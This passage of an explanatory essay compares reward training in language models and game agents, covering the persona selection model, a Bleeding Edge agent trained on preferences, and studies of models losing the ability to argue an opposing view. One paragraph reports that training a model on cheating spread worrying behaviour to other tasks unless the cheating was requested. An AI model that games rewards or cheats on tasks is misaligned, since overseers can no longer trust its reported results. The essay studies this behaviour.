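Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, talking to a chatbot is rather like talking to a character in a story the model is writing. Their evidence comes from models' behaviour and internal activity, and from how training on one task affects behaviour on others. Anthropic, which published the essay, maintains in a shorter account,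 *Persona selection model*, that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

According to a separate summary, *Persona selection model*, training that involved cheating had worrying effects on a model's other behaviour, but these disappeared when the developers explicitly asked for the cheating. The persona account's explanation is that cheating is evidence of a malicious character only when nobody asked for it. Suppose 5 per cent of the characters a model can play are malicious, and that malicious characters cheat 80 per cent of the time without being asked, while the others do so 4 per cent of the time. One unrequested cheat then raises the probability that the character is malicious from 5 to 51 per cent. If every character cheats equally often when asked, a requested cheat leaves the probability at 5 per cent.

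The result also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require the network to infer anything about character. A network trained to cheat on request may learn to associate cheating with the request, and so not cheat when nobody asks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to find effects that would be expected if the network inferred a kind of person, but not if it only generalized between similar tasks.

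Even supporters of the theory don't claim it explains everything. *The persona selection model* lists as an important open question whether a model might contain sources of agency outside the Assistant. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the theory to three training methods and points out that their effect depends on how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. That essay contains no new experiments.

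A persona gives a model a stable manner, so the model may be warm, careful and polite whether the topic is tax or poetry. A character can also have stable goals. For example, an Assistant whose goal is to get a user's program running might keep trying repairs after the first one fails. But a consistently polite tone is no evidence that the model will persist like this.

A game policy also has less of a character for reward to select. Someone who gives honest advice is probably a certain kind of person with other traits as well, whereas mining iron shows little about a player beyond a desire for iron and perhaps some skill. Reward could therefore give a language model a recognisable character but give a Minecraft policy only a more reliable set of routines.

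### A game agent trained on preferences

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison by putting a game agent through the training stages of a language model. They used Bleeding Edge, a team combat game in which players start at one of four points on an island and run for about ten seconds to one of three launch pads. Each pad throws them to a different part of the main map, so people choose a pad based on where their opponents are. The researchers wanted an agent that always took the same pad.

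| Stage | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 9,875 hours of play | Reached a pad in 56% of attempts, most often the middle one |
| Further cloning | 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad | Reached a pad in 89%, more evenly divided |
| Training on preferences | Comparisons of the agent's own runs | Reached the chosen pad in nearly 100% |

Instead of asking human judges for preferences, the researchers used a rule that ranked the chosen pad above the others, any pad above none, and faster runs above slower ones. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, again using the Bradley–Terry formula. When they built it on the cloned agent's network, about 100 comparisons were enough for it to predict more than 90 per cent of new ones. They then trained the agent with REINFORCE for 9,600 attempts. They found a KL anchor unnecessary, probably because they changed only the final part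 of the network.

The agent learned to go left reliably. When the researchers trained it to go right, it reached the correct pad in only about 40 per cent of attempts after a day of training. Before this stage, only 1 per cent of the successful runs to the right-hand pad had begun at the starting points on the right. So in the half of its attempts that began there, the agent almost never did what the reward was meant to reinforce. The further cloning had balanced the three pads but nearly eliminated runs from the right-hand starting points to the right-hand pad. Someone counting only the pads would have concluded that variety had increased.

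Without that further cloning, the agent learned the two directions more evenly but was less successful overall. The researchers solved the problem by having the agent copy the top 20 per cent of its own runs, as ranked by the reward model, before reinforcement learning. It then learned to go right in the same amount of time.

The reward model could also learn the wrong thing. One version, which did not use the cloned agent's network, became less accurate at judging runs to the right as it received more comparisons, until it was correct only about 20 per cent of the time. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give higher scores to short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84 per cent of the successful runs to the right had begun. This is the same kind of confusion as in CoinRun, but in the reward model rather than the agent. A measured reward can also be badly chosen,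 but its way of determining which pad the agent reached doesn't change during training.

The experiment shows that training on preferences can select one way of acting from a mixture of human players. It doesn't show collapse, since the other pads earned less reward, and it doesn't test for a stable goal, because nobody moved the pad or blocked the path. The best hint of persistence is that, before any training on reward, agents that had learned from the large collection of recordings sometimes missed a pad, hit the wall behind it and turned back, whereas agents trained only on the 300 successful runs kept running into the wall. The researchers call this anecdotal, but it suggests that cloning a broad range of play can produce some of the flexibility that people might attribute to reward.

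### What a prompt can still reach

Four differences limit how far results about games and robots carry over to language models.

| | Game and robot policies | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Usually measured, such as a win or a finished task | Often learned from people's comparisons |
| Length of an episode | Up to thousands of actions | Often a single reply |
| Instructions | None, a strategy summary or a short command | Almost anything a person can write |
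| Access to the base policy's behaviour | Mostly through more training | Partly through the prompt |

Episode length affects forgetting. Without an anchor, VPT seems to have lost its later skills before it could practise them. Developers can prompt a language model on any subject at any time, so it can practise one skill without first mastering another. This advantage shrinks when the model works through a long task by itself, because what it practises then depends on its earlier steps.

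Narrowing means something different for a language model because it can be given a wide range of instructions. Jelley and colleagues had to train separate agents for the left and right pads because their agents had no way to receive a request. A language model that favours one view by default might still argue for another when asked. If so, reward would have changed the default, but the model could still produce much of the mixture on request.

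Dierking and colleagues tested this by training three language models on everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, such as one that favors the individual and one that favors the group. For each of six cultural values in turn, they trained each model toward one side, then asked it new questions with and without an instruction to take a particular side. At first the models could follow either instruction. As training continued, they chose the trained side even when told to choose the other. The effect appeared under RLHF, DPO and plain copying of the preferred answers, so it did not depend on reinforcement learning. Under RLHF and DPO, it was stronger when the anchor was weaker.

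The researchers tested whether a model was defending a goal of its own by asking it which of the two answers expressed a given view. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed this question too. A model that held to its own view on purpose should still recognise the opposing one, so the result is better explained by a stable habit than by a stable goal. The model may still have had the knowledge, because the question offered the same two answers as the training, and a strong habit of picking one kind of answer could determine its choice whatever the question was.

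The ability also came back quickly when the researchers briefly trained versions of Llama-3.1 that had almost entirely lost it to recognise both views. The models' success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, and they largely kept their trained default. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this too. Much of the missing behaviour had therefore probably survived in the weights, even though ordinary prompts no longer produced it. The questions used in the brief training closely resembled the test instructions, which may have made the recovery look more complete than it was.

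These experiments were deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models learn from many values at once. They still show that being able to instruct a model does not guarantee that it can produce the base model's variety. The same test is harder on VPT, because teaching it to follow instructions, as STEVE-1's developers did, may itself restore lost skills.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to protect the default. Developers choose a target mix of views, $q$, and add a penalty for departing from it. If ordinary anchored training would give view $v$ a share $p(v)$, the new share is

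$$p^*(v) \propto p(v)^{1-\alpha}\, q(v)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (the target exactly). In the example of the moral question, ordinary training gave the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. With an even target, the share falls to 88 per cent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 60 per cent, the raters' original split, at $\alpha = 0.9$. Within each view, the better-rewarded replies still become more common.

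Drawing AlphaStar's strategy statistic $z$ at random from human games served a similar purpose. In a preliminary test on one language model, the penalty moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target, while reward made the model one-sided on another value. No one has yet tested whether the penalty also preserves the model's ability to take the other side on request.
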